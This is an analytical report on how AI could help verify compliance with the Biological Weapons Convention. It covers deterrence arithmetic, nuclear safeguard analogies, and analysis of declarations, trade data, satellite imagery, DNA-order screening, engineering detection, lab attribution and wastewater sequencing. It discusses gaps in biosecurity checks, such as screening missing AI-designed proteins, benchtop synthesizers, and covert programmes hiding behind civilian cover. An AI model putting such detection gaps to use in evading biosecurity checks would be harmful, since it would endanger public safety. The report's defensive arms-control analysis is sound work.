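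For a treaty, let B be what a government gains from cheating unseen, C what it loses if caught, and p the chance of being caught over the life of the programme. If complying counts as zero, cheating is worth (1 − p)B − pC on average. That is less than zero, so cheating does not pay, when:

p > B / (B + C)

If the loss from being caught equals the gain from cheating, p has to exceed 50 per cent to deter the government. If the loss is nine times the gain, p only has to exceed 10 per cent, but if the loss is a quarter of the gain, p has to exceed 80 per cent. If there is no loss, no system can deter the government. The 65 per cent chance from the ten-year example would be enough if the loss were a little over half the gain.

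Under the BWC, C may be small, because the treaty contains no automatic penalty and a veto can block a Security Council investigation. The Soviet Union had in effect been caught by the time Western leaders were pressing Gorbachev in private, but it lost very little. Iraq lost far more, but only because it had been defeated in a war and was already under sanctions.

In practice, p has to be the chance that other governments detect a breach and act on it. Suppose a government's loss from a full penalty would be four times its gain from a breach, so that a 20 per cent chance of suffering the penalty would deter it. If other governments acted on only one discovery in ten, even perfect detection would give a 10 per cent chance, which is too low. NTI, in a collection of essays on why states want biological weapons, notes that thinking about how to discourage them is less developed than in the nuclear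 field.

False alarms weaken deterrence, because a government that expects to be accused anyway gains less from behaving well. Avenhaus includes this in the model. If α is the chance that an honest government faces a false accusation and F is what the accusation costs it, the condition becomes:

p > (B + αF) / (B + C)

When B and C are equal and the loss from a false accusation is half as large, a 20 per cent chance of falsely accusing an honest government raises the detection chance needed for deterrence from 50 to 55 per cent. That increase is modest, but in the model false alarms also harm the inspector. An inspector who expects good behaviour would therefore rather not check, and once the inspector stops checking, a government gains by cheating. Avenhaus finds that the inspector can solve this problem by committing publicly and credibly to checking every time and announcing the false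 alarm rate in advance. A monitoring system that governments could switch off whenever it became embarrassing would not meet that condition.

The calculation also assumes a government that weighs costs and benefits. *Treaty Verification with an Uncertain Partner* (Weissenberger, 1991) adds governments that always comply and governments that always violate, and the inspector is unsure which kind it faces. No realistic level of p will deter a government determined to have the weapons, so the value of detecting it is that other countries have time to respond. If a government would never cheat, any alarm the system raises will be false.

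The formula shows that a mediocre monitoring system backed by serious penalties can deter violations better than an excellent system with no penalties. It cannot give a precise figure for the required accuracy, because nobody can measure B or C for a real government.

### What nuclear inspectors have that biology lacks

Nuclear inspectors work to agreed figures for how much missing material matters and how soon they should detect the loss. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material that could be enough to make a nuclear explosive. That amount is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235.

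The 2001 edition of the agency's safeguards glossary also sets goals for timeliness. Inspectors should detect the loss of a significant quantity within one month for unirradiated material that a state could use directly in a weapon, within three months for irradiated material of the same kind, and within a year for material that would need further enrichment or similar processing. These periods roughly follow the time a state would need to turn each material into weapon components. The glossary also gives detection probabilities of 90 per cent ("high") and 20 per cent ("low") for planning how much material to measure. The IAEA usually sets the false alarm probability at 5 per cent or less, to limit the number of discrepancies that inspectors have to investigate.

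A false-alarm rate of 5 per cent is tolerable when inspectors can go back and measure the material again. The same rate across the 10,000 biological sites would produce about 500 false alarms, and inspectors would have nothing comparable to measure to check them.

Biological agents have no obvious significant quantity. Tucker writes in a Stimson Center report that kilograms of some agents would be militarily significant, compared with tons of chemical nerve agents. Even a threshold in kilograms would be of little use, because a laboratory below it one month could grow enough to exceed it the next. Another difficulty is that, under the general purpose criterion, a vaccine maker may lawfully hold far more of an organism than a weapons laboratory does. In 1993 the Ad Hoc Group of Governmental Experts noted that many possible verification measures would first need agreed lists of types and quantities,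 and that such lists were "difficult to construct at this stage".

Timeliness is no easier to define. *Timely inspection and deterrence* describes a "critical time", the longest that a violation can go undetected before the agreement fails in its purpose. For plutonium, this period starts when somebody removes the material, but a biological programme may have no such starting point. If monitoring had relied on detecting production at the Soviet standby plants, inspectors might have had only months to do so. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Environment and Biosecurity* notes that people can also remove evidence quickly by cleaning a biological site, as Iraq did before the first inspectors came.

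Members of the BWC could choose a target, such as a 50 per cent chance of detecting a programme within five years. That would require about a 13 per cent chance of detection each year, if the chance in one year were independent of the others. But they would have to base the target on a political judgement about acceptable risk, not on a physical quantity.

The nuclear detection probabilities cover only the accounting for nuclear material, most of which the state has declared. In the 1990s, after discovering undeclared nuclear activities in several countries, the IAEA began to assess each state as a whole, using all the information it had. Searching for undeclared sites is much closer to what a biological monitoring system would have to do, and the agency promises "credible assurances" rather than certainty.

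### Testing a system with almost no known cases

A sensitivity of 90 per cent is very hard to demonstrate. Machine-learning systems usually learn from thousands of labelled cases, but historians can document only a handful of state biological weapons programmes since 1975. A programme may have included dozens of sites, but sites run by the same people under the same cover story are not independent examples. Most of the records are decades old and on paper, and officials falsified or destroyed many of them.

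The known cases are also a biased sample, because they are the ones that came to light. A model trained on Iraq might learn to associate weapons programmes with enormous imports of growth medium, which a later programme could avoid. The supposedly innocent examples are uncertain too, and if one of those laboratories is secretly making weapons, the model will learn to treat its activity as normal.

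Testing a model on a few known cases would reveal little about its accuracy. If it correctly identified five out of five known violators, its developers could be 95 per cent confident only that its sensitivity was above about 55 per cent. To show at the same confidence level that its sensitivity was above 90 per cent, they would need 29 independent cases with no misses. To show that its false positive rate was below 0.045 per cent, they would need to test it on about 6,700 sites known to be innocent, with no false flags.

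Large language models are hard to test on famous cases such as Al Hakam and Biopreparat, because their training data probably includes accounts of them. A model that recognises a case from its training data hasn't shown that it can detect a threat. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, on the blog osint4cbrne, proposes a test for chemical threats that tries to avoid this. Testers would give a model realistic fragments, such as a customs anomaly or an image of a facility, and see whether it picked out the right signal. They would use publicly documented cases, paired with similar but innocent ones. They would then measure how many threats the model found, how often it raised false alarms and whether its stated confidence was justified.

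Testers could supply some of the missing examples for biology by planting invented cases. One team could invent a facility, with plausible purchases, staff and publications, and hide its records among those of real laboratories. A second team, not knowing whether the facility existed or where it was, would run the system and investigate the flags. The testers could vary the size of the facility and add equally unusual but innocent ones, such as a contract laboratory that rarely publishes. With enough of these exercises, they could estimate how sensitivity falls as a programme gets smaller, which they cannot learn from historical records.

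The estimate would hold only for the kinds of programme the testers had thought of. The testers would also have to plant false records, because a real violator may feed the system misleading data, and a score on honest data would overstate its performance. Nuclear inspectors already plan on the assumption that a state which diverts material will also try to conceal it. Smith and colleagues describe proposals to use AI to detect biological weapons programmes as "largely untested".

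## What could AI find in declarations, publications, trade records and satellite images?

Governments can learn a good deal about another country's biological activities without sending anyone there. *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?*, published in Georgetown Security Studies Review, presents this off-site analysis as one of the most immediate uses for AI, because BWC members have been wary of letting outsiders into their laboratories. A model would only produce leads. People would review them, and a government would decide whether any of them justified a question under Article V.

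In *How AI Can Help Enforce the Biological Weapons Convention*, Annett, Giordano and Melley argue more broadly that AI is a powerful tool for finding patterns and anomalies in dual-use research, purchasing networks, satellite images and other open sources. They add that other countries will accept the results only if the system rests on multilateral cooperation and international standards, and that AI cannot replace human judgement on whether a state has complied. The quality of the leads would depend first on what each kind of record contains.

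### Declarations

CBM reports are the only data that members produce specifically for the treaty. Smith and colleagues cite figures from the BWC's support unit showing that, of the 189 members, 60 have reported every year since 2020, 76 in some of those years, and 53 in none. Reporting began in 1987, but by mid-2025, 35 members had never submitted a report. Participation used to be lower, and 2021 was the first year in which more than half of the members reported, according to *BWC Confidence‐Building Measures*.

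Many of the reports are also closed to the public. Governments had restricted 74 of 113 submissions, or 65 per cent, according to the support unit's 2025 annual report, cited in Georgetown Security Studies Review. A university using public data could therefore run a model on only 39 reports, from about a fifth of the members, while a member government could run the same model on all 113.

Once a model has turned the reports into a table, it can compare them with outside sources. For example, scientists at an institute might publish work that requires high containment when their government's report lists no such laboratory there. The government may be hiding the laboratory, but the scientists may also have done the experiments abroad. Or the official who compiled the report may not have known about the laboratory, because the information is often spread across several ministries.

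A missing report is an even weaker sign. Smith and colleagues conclude from studies of BWC reporting that governments fail to report mainly because they lack staff and continuity, and less because they object. They suggest that officials could use a language model to draft the report from their own licensing records and laws. This might help monitoring more than any analysis of the finished reports, because more governments might submit them. Officials would also be less involved in preparing the information they sign for, so Smith and colleagues want a named person to remain responsible.

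The declaration forms limit what a model can extract. Members last changed the forms in 2011, and only slightly, according to a UN transcript of a Working Group meeting in August 2025. A government can tick "nothing new to declare" for a whole topic. Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes adding a few fields that computers can read easily, which would cut transcription errors without exposing sensitive science.

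Smith and colleagues also discuss storing a digital fingerprint of each report, with the time of submission, in a shared record that nobody can alter unnoticed. If a government later changed its 2027 report, the new version would not match the stored fingerprint. This would protect the history of what a government had declared, but it would not detect a report that was false from the start. A government that repeated the same false account every year would also pass every check for consistency.

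### Publications and patents

Scientific papers record who worked on what, where and with whom, and often who funded it. The warning sign that analysts mention most often is a group that used to publish regularly and then stops, perhaps because its work has become secret. A program can look for this by estimating how much each group normally publishes and searching for gaps too long to be chance.

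When a large group stops publishing, chance is easy to rule out as the cause. Suppose a group publishes an average of 24 papers a year, or six a quarter, and the papers appear independently. The probability that it publishes nothing in a given quarter is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25 per cent. Among 1,000 such groups, about ten quarters a year would be empty by chance. If the program waits for six months without a paper, the probability falls to about six in a million, and something has almost certainly changed.

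Small groups are harder to monitor this way. A group that averages four papers a year has a 1.8 per cent chance of publishing nothing in a given year, even if its work has not changed. The program would have to wait for two years of silence to bring that chance down to 0.03 per cent. Papers also appear months or years after the work they describe, so a group could continue to publish old results well into a secret project. With a weapons programme as short as Iraq's, this kind of alarm might come only near the end.

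Even a real gap in publications can have many innocent causes. The lead scientist may have retired, a grant may have run out, the institute may have changed its name, or a drug company may have bought the rights to the results. A language model can check for some of these by searching for the new name or a retirement notice, which makes it much more useful than a program that only counts papers.

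AI can also sort papers by subject, which could reveal that an institute has stopped publishing on one disease even though its total output has held steady. It could also show that five specialists stopped publishing within a few months of each other, though the institute's website still lists them as staff. Analysts would struggle to spot such changes by hand across 17,000 institutions. But a covert programme need not produce them, since its scientists can keep publishing the civilian part of their work as cover.

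Some officials want AI to look for dangerous research in published papers rather than for missing papers. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, listed "flagging potentially problematic research" among the uses for AI he presented in Geneva in December 2025, according to The Trench's *A very thin gruel, indeed*. A model could probably do this well, but the results would not show whether a state is breaking the ban. Scientists who publish a risky experiment have made it public, and Article I permits the experiment if its purpose is peaceful. Flagging such papers is unlikely to lead to a secret weapons plant, though it may help a government oversee its own laboratories.

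Patents are unlikely to reveal a weapons programme, because applicants have to explain their inventions publicly. They are more useful for testing a cover story. A supposedly commercial plant should leave some trace of business, such as patents, product registrations, advertisements or customers. Al Hakam, for which Iraq could not produce even a public announcement, would have failed this test. A model could run the check on thousands of companies, though it would also flag honest ones that rely on trade secrets or make unpatented products under contract. Patent offices usually publish applications only about 18 months after filing, so a new company's applications may not be visible at first.

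The literature also doesn't cover part of the field, as CSET's search for BSL-3 laboratories suggested, so even a model that read every paper without error would miss that part.

### Trade and procurement

Every legal shipment between two countries should appear twice, once in the exporter's customs records and once in the importer's. A program can compare the two sets for differences. If one country records exports of 40 tonnes of growth medium to a neighbour, and the neighbour records imports of 25, somebody may have diverted the other 15 tonnes or disguised it as something else.

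More often the difference will have an ordinary explanation. Goods that leave in December may arrive in January and be counted in the next year's imports. The exporter may name the port where a ship first stops, while the importer names the country of origin. Two customs services may classify the same product differently. Importers also often include freight and insurance in the value, which exporters usually leave out. A model can learn the normal size of these discrepancies for each pair of countries and flag only unusual ones, but honest trade will still produce many unusual discrepancies.

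The classification of goods sets a harder limit on what trade records can reveal. Most countries use the same customs codes, but only for the first six digits. One six-digit code covers all prepared culture media, whether a hospital uses them to identify an infection, a vaccine plant to grow bacteria, or a biotechnology company to grow animal cells. Specialised equipment may share a code with unrelated machinery. The records therefore show that a country imported more goods in a broad class, but usually omit the model, the final user and the purpose.

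UNSCOM's case about Iraq's growth medium depended on details that customs statistics omit, such as the types of medium and the size of the drums. Someone running AI on public trade data in 1988 might have noticed an odd rise in imports, but would have needed the suppliers' invoices to explain it. Purchases from domestic suppliers would not appear in the data, which matters most for countries with large biotechnology industries.

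Export licences contain better information, because exporters of controlled equipment normally have to name the buyer and the intended use. But the licences are confidential, and each country keeps its own. Smith and colleagues report that companies and authorities already use AI tools for tasks such as classifying products, and customs services use pattern recognition to decide what to examine more closely. One obstacle to wider use is that licensing systems store data in different formats and often cannot exchange it.

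Smith and colleagues also describe how a shared digital ledger could protect the certificates in which buyers state what they will do with the goods. Exporters and the authorities along the route would each see the parts they were entitled to, and the ledger would record every change. A buyer could still submit a false certificate, but altering it later would be much riskier. Researchers have built a prototype, MATCH 2.0, for resolving discrepancies in the trade in chemicals covered by the CWC, which suggests that the matching problem is technically manageable. But companies and governments may decline to take part. TradeLens, a ledger that Maersk and IBM built for the shipping industry, failed partly because too few participants saw a reason to join.

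Public tenders and company registers could supply some of the information missing from customs data. A model can detect that three small firms buying similar equipment share an address or a director, even if their names appear in different alphabets. This might have caught some of Iraq's orders of equipment for Al Hakam, which it placed in other organisations' names. But hospitals and universities also buy through agents, and a secret military project has no reason to advertise for bids. A sudden rise in orders, which Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests as a flag, could equally follow an epidemic or the opening of a hospital.

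### Satellite images

A satellite image shows the outside of a site at a known time. Commercial satellites can distinguish details about 30 centimetres across, so a building the size of a tennis court, roughly 260 square metres, would fill nearly 2,900 pixels. Even a small high-containment laboratory is therefore visible if it has its own building. But its roof looks like any other roof, and many laboratories occupy only a floor or a few rooms of a larger building.

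| What an image might show | Why an analyst might look closer | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A new building at a known institute | The government has not declared it | It contains offices, or the next report will include it |
| Double fences and guard posts | The army may use the site | Laboratories with dangerous microbes need protection |
| Buildings set far apart | The designers may have feared an attack | Land was cheap, or fire rules required it |
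| Large ventilation units | The building may have high containment | Drug factories and animal houses need clean air |
| Roadblocks and decontamination vehicles | An accident may have released something | The authorities are fighting a natural outbreak or holding an exercise |

Software could do the tedious work of checking satellite images of every known site each week and reporting new construction. Analysts could then compare this dated history with what the government declares. If officials claimed that a plant had always made animal feed, old images might show that the army had fenced it off before the first delivery of raw materials.

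Satellite images would have helped more with some of the known programmes than with others. Al Hakam's air defences and widely spaced, bunker-like buildings would have given a good analyst with recent images reason to ask about the site. At Al Dawrah, Iraq made toxin inside an existing vaccine plant, and no improvement in cameras or software would have made that visible from above.

### Putting the records together

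Each kind of record is weak evidence on its own, and the argument for AI rests largely on combining them. The first step is to work out which records refer to the same place. An institute may appear under its official name in a declaration, under an English translation in a paper, under its purchasing agent's name in a customs file and as coordinates in an image. Analysts spend much of their time matching such records, and language models are well suited to the task.

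Suppose an agricultural institute has stopped publishing on one animal disease. Satellite images show a new wing with heavy ventilation, a related firm has imported several large fermenters, and the government's latest CBM report does not mention the wing. Together these facts justify a polite question that might never have occurred to anyone looking at only one source. They also fit a company that is about to start making a veterinary vaccine and has asked its scientists not to publish until it has a patent. Because this innocent explanation accounts for all four facts, their number alone does not make it less likely.

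Georgetown Security Studies Review also suggests that models could forecast emerging risks from funding, trade and research trends. That is more ambitious, because a model would need past examples of covert weapons work to learn from, and there are very few. A model could more plausibly forecast where ordinary capacity is growing, which would at least help governments anticipate where their information will soon be out of date.

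### What has anyone tested?

There is little publicly documented experience of using AI with the BWC. Smith and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that nobody had yet used AI tools to support CBM reporting, and that members had held only exploratory discussions of AI-enabled verification. When DiNanno presented the American ideas in December 2025, the United States had submitted no working paper explaining how a system would work.

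The most relevant exercise tested the information sources rather than an AI system. VERTIC, a British organisation that studies treaty verification, and King's College London used acquisition path analysis, a method borrowed from nuclear inspectors. According to UNIDIR (2026), they mapped the steps from acquiring an agent to having a weapon in hypothetical weapons programmes. For each step, they listed "observables", the traces an outsider might detect, and assessed which monitoring measures would pick them up. When they applied this method to the existing CBMs, they found important gaps.

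That result matters for AI because a model can only find a trace that some record contains. The method could also help designers decide what to collect. If a step leaves traces only in purchasing records, better access to those records would do more to reveal it than another year of satellite images. This kind of exercise cannot measure how often a system would detect a real programme, because the people running it choose both the scenarios and the traces.

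Georgetown Security Studies Review proposes a one-year voluntary pilot in which a model would search CBM reports and public data for leads. A state would receive an explanation of any concern and time to reply in writing. The organisers would judge the pilot by how complete and consistent the reports became, how many questions the leads prompted and how governments resolved them, how many states took part, and whether those states found the process fair and not too burdensome. These are sensible measures for a reporting aid, but a system could score well on all of them and still be unable to find a hidden programme, because the pilot would not show what the system had missed. Planting invented facilities in the data would give the organisers at least some idea of what it was missing.

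In *How the Biological Weapons Convention could verify treaty compliance*, Revill (2024) suggests a successor to VEREX that would assess old and new verification technologies. This group would be a natural place to run such trials, and it could also estimate detection rates, which the VEREX experts did not do.

Supporters often point to nuclear work as a precedent. NTI cites its own use of machine learning against nuclear proliferation to show that it supports using technology in the BWC, and Smith and colleagues mention research on software that recognises objects and movement in safeguards video. A program searching the world for undeclared biological activity would lack two advantages that inspectors have with safeguards video, where they choose the camera's position and know roughly what should happen in front of it.

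### How far to trust the models

Language models can read forms and free text in many languages, so one should be able to work through 113 declarations and compare each with those from earlier years. Reading is therefore less of an obstacle than it was in 1993, when VEREX worried about paying translators.

A language model's consistency is a bigger concern than its ability. It can give different answers to the same question on different runs, or when somebody rewords the question slightly. If a government ran a system twice and got two different lists of suspects, it would have trouble persuading anyone to trust either one.

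Small error rates also add up when a program compares records. Suppose a model reads each facility's entry correctly 97 per cent of the time. Comparing two years requires two correct readings, so about 6 per cent of comparisons would contain an error. Among 1,000 facilities, that could produce about 59 false reports of change. If 20 facilities had really changed, about three-quarters of the reported changes would be false. At 99.9 per cent accuracy, there would be only about two false reports.

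Operators can reduce such mistakes by running the model several times and having it show the passage behind every entry, so that a person can check a flag in seconds. This works less well for omissions, because the model has no passage to show for a laboratory it overlooked.

A general-purpose model can't support a claim about a satellite image by quoting a passage, so if it reports a ventilation unit on a blurred roof, somebody has to check the image. Specialised software for detecting new construction has a narrower task, since it doesn't have to work out what a building is for. It therefore makes sense to use such software to find changes and have a trained analyst interpret them.

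Deliberate deception would make all of this harder. Vogel, writing for Centrum Balticum, warns of data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the information a system relies on, and of models that generate false information. A state could plant records to protect itself or incriminate a rival. She also notes that AI can help spread false accusations, such as Russian claims about biological weapons work by the United States and its partners. A system that used social media as evidence might count thousands of copies of one claim as separate reports.

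### Is the limit in the analysis or in the data?

The main limit on text analysis is now the data. Even perfect analysis would lack declarations from the 35 members that have never filed one, and customs codes would not show why a buyer wanted a tonne of growth medium. Better analysis of satellite images would still help, but mostly in detecting changes to the outside of buildings.

According to Vogel, more documents might also fail to reveal tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by working together and rarely write down. Past weapons programmes depended heavily on it. Purchase records may show that an institute owns the right equipment, but not whether its staff can make it work. Vogel therefore recommends pairing analysts with software, and complains that threat assessment focuses mostly on the technology.

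Better analysis is most useful where the information already exists but nobody has compared it. The BWC has no formal capacity to compile or summarise the CBM reports, so even a simple table of all 113 reports, showing changes from the previous year, would be an improvement. It would cost little and need no new powers, provided members agreed to let someone use the restricted reports.

A covert programme is harder to find, because the people running it decide much of what outsiders can read. The most useful additions would be records they do not fully control, such as suppliers' sales data showing the exact product and buyer. *Enhancing Transparency for Bioscience Research and Development* (Paxton and Yassif, 2025) groups the options for greater openness under data collection and analysis, the procedures that support them, and the institutions that would house them. AI has made the analysis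 much cheaper, but someone still has to persuade companies and governments to hand over the sales records.

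## What could AI find in DNA orders and biological samples?

Unlike a customs record, an order for synthetic DNA contains the exact sequence the customer wants, along with a name and an address. Many biotechnology projects now begin with such an order. Samples from patients, sewage or air could add evidence that does not depend on paperwork, because a microbe's genome may show that somebody altered it.

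### Screening DNA orders

In synthesis screening, manufacturers of DNA and RNA check what a customer has ordered and who the customer is. Software first compares the order with a database of sequences of concern, mostly genes that come from regulated microbes or encode regulated toxins, and looks for close matches as well as identical ones. Harmful microbes share many genes with harmless relatives, so a match does not prove that the order is dangerous. A specialist therefore checks what the matching gene does and may ask the customer to explain the order.

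The company also checks the customer. Its staff try to confirm that the person and the institution exist, that the delivery address belongs to the institution, and that the DNA fits the kind of work done there. A vaccine laboratory may have a good reason to order part of a dangerous microbe's DNA, while a private individual probably does not. The customer check is the only part of screening that gives evidence about the purpose of an order, and Article I depends on purpose.

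Screening DNA orders is also a weak check on a government. It works best against people who cannot explain why they want the DNA, and a state can give its scientists an institute, a job title and a public research programme. Biopreparat's institutes, with their civilian cover, would probably have passed as legitimate customers.

Matching DNA orders against a database fails when a dangerous sequence resembles nothing in it. Georgetown Security Studies Review adds that manufacturers do not all have the same lists. It suggests supplementing the lists with genomic language models such as Evo 2, which learn patterns from large numbers of genomes much as chatbots learn them from text. Developers can train such a model on sequences with known functions, such as genes for toxins and for harmless proteins. The model can then estimate what an unfamiliar sequence would do, even if it resembles no listed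 gene. The manufacturer would have a person review the orders with the highest risk scores before making the DNA.

In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) found that existing screening software missed thousands of AI-designed protein variants, and that detection improved after a team updated the algorithms.

Predicting what a DNA sequence does would make screening less dependent on lists of known threats, which suits a treaty that has no list of forbidden agents. But a model that correctly recognised a toxin gene would flag an order from a company developing an antidote as readily as one from a weapons laboratory. The reviewer would still have to judge the order's purpose from what the customer said about it.

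Many orders may not go through these checks. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, have agreed to a common protocol for screening orders and customers, but joining is voluntary. Companies outside the group have to screen only if their government or customers require it. The Belfer Center's *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology* says that existing US rules improve screening for federally funded research but do not bind every private manufacturer. It recommends mandatory screening of all orders longer than 50 nucleotides (the letters of DNA), checks on every customer, and a central AI system that could examine orders from different companies together. The US government will find it harder to persuade other countries to accept AI monitoring while some American manufacturers can lawfully skip these checks.

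Other countries could verify a national screening law fairly easily by reading it and asking manufacturers how they apply it. Zakaria and Naik include rules on synthesis screening among the measures they would expect of a BWC member. A good law would be evidence that the government is trying to keep dangerous DNA away from private groups, but not evidence about the government's own laboratories, because a state could enforce strict rules on everyone else while running a covert programme.

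### States that make their own DNA

A state can also avoid commercial screening by making its own DNA in a laboratory with a machine called a benchtop synthesizer. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) explains that a scientist who has one can go from a design to a product without a gatekeeper. James Diggans, a biosecurity specialist interviewed for the article, points to a 2023 US executive order that encourages equipment makers to screen their buyers. The Belfer Center would go further and have the US government license sensitive equipment, register its owners and track every transfer.

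A register like this would show a monitoring system who owned a synthesizer, but not what they made with it. Each government would run its own register, so a government with a covert programme could leave its laboratories off, or have a domestic manufacturer supply them without recording the sale. Purchases from abroad would be harder to hide, because the seller would have its own copy of the invoice. Sellers' records helped expose Iraq's imports of growth medium.

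Some weapons work needs no synthetic DNA. Iraq made its biological agents from natural organisms, so even perfect screening of DNA orders would have found nothing suspicious.

### Recognising engineered DNA

If investigators have a sample of a microbe, they can look for signs that somebody engineered it. One sign is a join between DNA from different sources. For example, a sequence may closely match a known virus up to a certain point and then match something unrelated.

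IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran a six-year programme called Finding Engineering-Linked Indicators (FELIX) to develop tools for detecting genetic engineering. According to IARPA's *FELIX*, existing methods were typically costly and slow and could detect only some kinds of engineering. *What are our genetic engineering detection capabilities?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says most earlier research was on plants, apparently because of European rules on genetically modified organisms.

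FELIX produced one laboratory platform and four computer models for analysing DNA. Berkeley Lab's *Natural or Not?* (2023) describes how a team under Susan Celniker tested them on biological samples that it made progressively harder, which is a sensible way to find out where a detector starts to fail. But according to the forum post, many of the results were still unpublished at the time, and a government accused on the basis of such a tool would want to know its error rates.

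*Synsor*, a later detector, has published error rates. Its developers tested it on natural yeast DNA, which they had assembled into 517 long stretches, and it wrongly classified 16 of them (3.1 per cent) as engineered. The stretches came from four sets of data, each containing at least three of the errors, so an investigator who treated one flagged stretch as proof would have concluded that all four sets came from engineered yeast. A larger genome gives a detector more chances to make a mistake, so investigators need to examine the flagged stretches themselves.

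Correctly identifying a genome as engineered would not show that anyone had broken the treaty, because much genetic engineering is lawful. A natural genome would not clear a state either, because states can make weapons from natural strains, as Iraq did. Detecting engineering is most useful when it contradicts an official explanation. If a government attributed an outbreak to a natural strain and the genome contained an artificial insertion, it would have to explain the insertion.

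### Tracing a design to a laboratory

After somebody mailed letters containing anthrax in the United States in 2001, investigators spent nearly a decade and about $100 million trying to find the source. The National Academy of Sciences then reported that the scientific evidence alone was not enough for a definite conclusion about the origin. *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity* (Alley et al., 2020) uses this case to argue for tools that can link engineered DNA to its designer.

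Such tools rely on the fact that genetic engineers can achieve the same result in many ways. Two laboratories that want a cell to make a certain protein may choose different genetic switches to turn the gene on and different methods of joining the pieces of DNA. They may also use different DNA sequences for the gene, because several three-letter codes can stand for the same building block of a protein. Lewis and colleagues (2020) point out in *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* that training, habit and available resources all influence these choices.

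A classifier learns the habits from thousands of sequences, each labelled with the laboratory that deposited it. The model predicts the laboratory, compares its prediction with the label and adjusts itself to make similar mistakes less likely. Researchers then test it on sequences whose labels they have withheld. Nielsen and Voigt (2018), in *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, found that their model often identified a laboratory by a combination of choices that were each fairly common, rather than by a single distinctive one.

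Researchers trained a neural network on 42,364 plasmid sequences from 2,230 laboratories. Plasmids are usually small rings of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. The sequences all came from Addgene, a repository through which laboratories share plasmids. Later studies used more of Addgene's collection and got much better results.

| Year and method | Correct laboratory ranked first | Correct laboratory in the top ten |
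|---|---|---|
| 2018, neural network | 48% | 70% |
| 2020, another type of neural network | 70% | 85% |
| 2021, direct comparison of sequences | 76% | 85% |
| 2020 competition, winning team | 81.9% | 94.9% |
| Four prizewinning competition entries combined | 83.1% | 95.1% |

*PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment* (Wang, Kille and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that can pick out the stretches of DNA that led to its answer, so another scientist can check them. This would give an accused state much more to respond to than a bare score.

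The competition drew entries from 299 teams. Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues (2022), in *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge*, also measured how well the models could rule laboratories out. The combined model had to list 177 of the 1,314 categories to include the right one 99 per cent of the time. That list is too long to support an accusation, but it excludes about 87 per cent of the categories. A falsely accused state might use such a result in its defence, provided that its laboratories had shared enough of their work to train the model to recognise them.

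Governments should be wary of the probabilities that the models attach to their answers. Crook and colleagues found an average gap of 23.5 percentage points between confidence and accuracy for three of the four prizewinners' models. The fourth had a gap of 3.4 points. The organisers scored teams on their rankings and did not penalise overconfidence, so future developers could probably reduce the problem by rewarding accurate probabilities.

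A greater problem for verification is that these models can attribute a design only to laboratories in their training data. A model divides all of its confidence among those laboratories, even when the true designer is not one of them, so it may identify an innocent laboratory whose design habits are similar.

Of the 3,751 laboratories in the competition data, 2,438 had deposited fewer than ten plasmids each, too few for a model to learn from. The researchers who prepared the data put these laboratories in one category, "Unknown Engineered". A model could therefore assign a plasmid to this category, but not identify which laboratory had made it. A covert weapons laboratory would presumably deposit nothing, and there is no reason to assume that its designs would resemble those of laboratories that deposited only a few.

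Alley's model could also infer a laboratory's country, which might be enough for a treaty between states, but it would still need examples from that country. Scientists who trained abroad may also keep habits they learned there. The tests used only plasmids from a well-organised database, whereas investigators of an outbreak would usually have the genome of a whole virus or bacterium. Crook and colleagues describe a "gulf" between the competition and practical use.

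AI-designed DNA may be harder to attribute, because some of the design will come from a model rather than a scientist. One response is to have the model leave a watermark, a hidden pattern that someone with the right key can detect. *Tracing model-generated DNA with position-independent watermarking* (Provatas, Galanopoulos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) tested this with genomic language models. The detector found the watermark in all 3,088 marked sequences from each model, even after a single-letter change. On ordinary sequences, the false positive rate was at most 0.85 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

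A watermark would help a developer determine whether somebody had used its model to design a suspicious sequence. It would be much less useful against a government that trains its own model, because the government could leave the watermark out. The lack of a watermark would therefore not show that a sequence was natural or designed by a human.

### How much sewage does a laboratory have to sequence?

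Investigators can look for unusual organisms in sewage before anyone has identified a suspect. Most established wastewater tests look for particular microbes, such as the virus that causes COVID-19. Metagenomic sequencing instead reads fragments of whatever genetic material is in the sample, so it can detect organisms nobody thought to look for. Software compares the fragments, called reads, with known genomes.

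But very few of the reads come from viruses that infect people. Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues analysed four collections of sewage data in *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses*. In the typical sample, these viruses accounted for 2.5 to 18 reads per million, depending on the collection. A new virus that had infected only a few people would account for a tiny fraction of those reads.

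Suppose that 1 per cent of the people connected to a sewer have caught a virus similar to SARS-CoV-2, and that analysts want to see 100 reads of it before they count it as detected. In the most favourable collection, the virus would make up about 0.24 of every million reads. The laboratory would need:

100 ÷ 0.00000024 ≈ 420 million reads a week

Grimm and colleagues put the number at 430 million, using unrounded figures. In the least favourable collection, it was 260 billion, about 600 times as many. The study attributes such differences largely to the sewers and to how scientists collected and processed the samples. An agreed laboratory method might reduce the differences, but a treaty body could not change a city's sewers.

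The cost varies just as widely. Detecting the virus once 1 per cent of people had caught it would cost between $144,000 and $11.8 million a year for a single site. Detecting it when only 0.01 per cent had caught it would cost about $2 million under the best conditions and more than $1 billion under the worst. Norovirus, a stomach virus that spreads through faeces, is much easier to find in sewage, and detecting it once 1 per cent of people had caught it would cost at most $141,000.

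Laboratories can use chemical probes to pick out chosen viruses before sequencing. In the two collections where scientists had used probes, the cost of detecting SARS-CoV-2 at the earlier stage fell to between $69,100 and $287,000. But the probes target known viruses and may make it harder to find anything else. A health service could accept that trade-off more easily than a treaty body worried about a newly designed agent.

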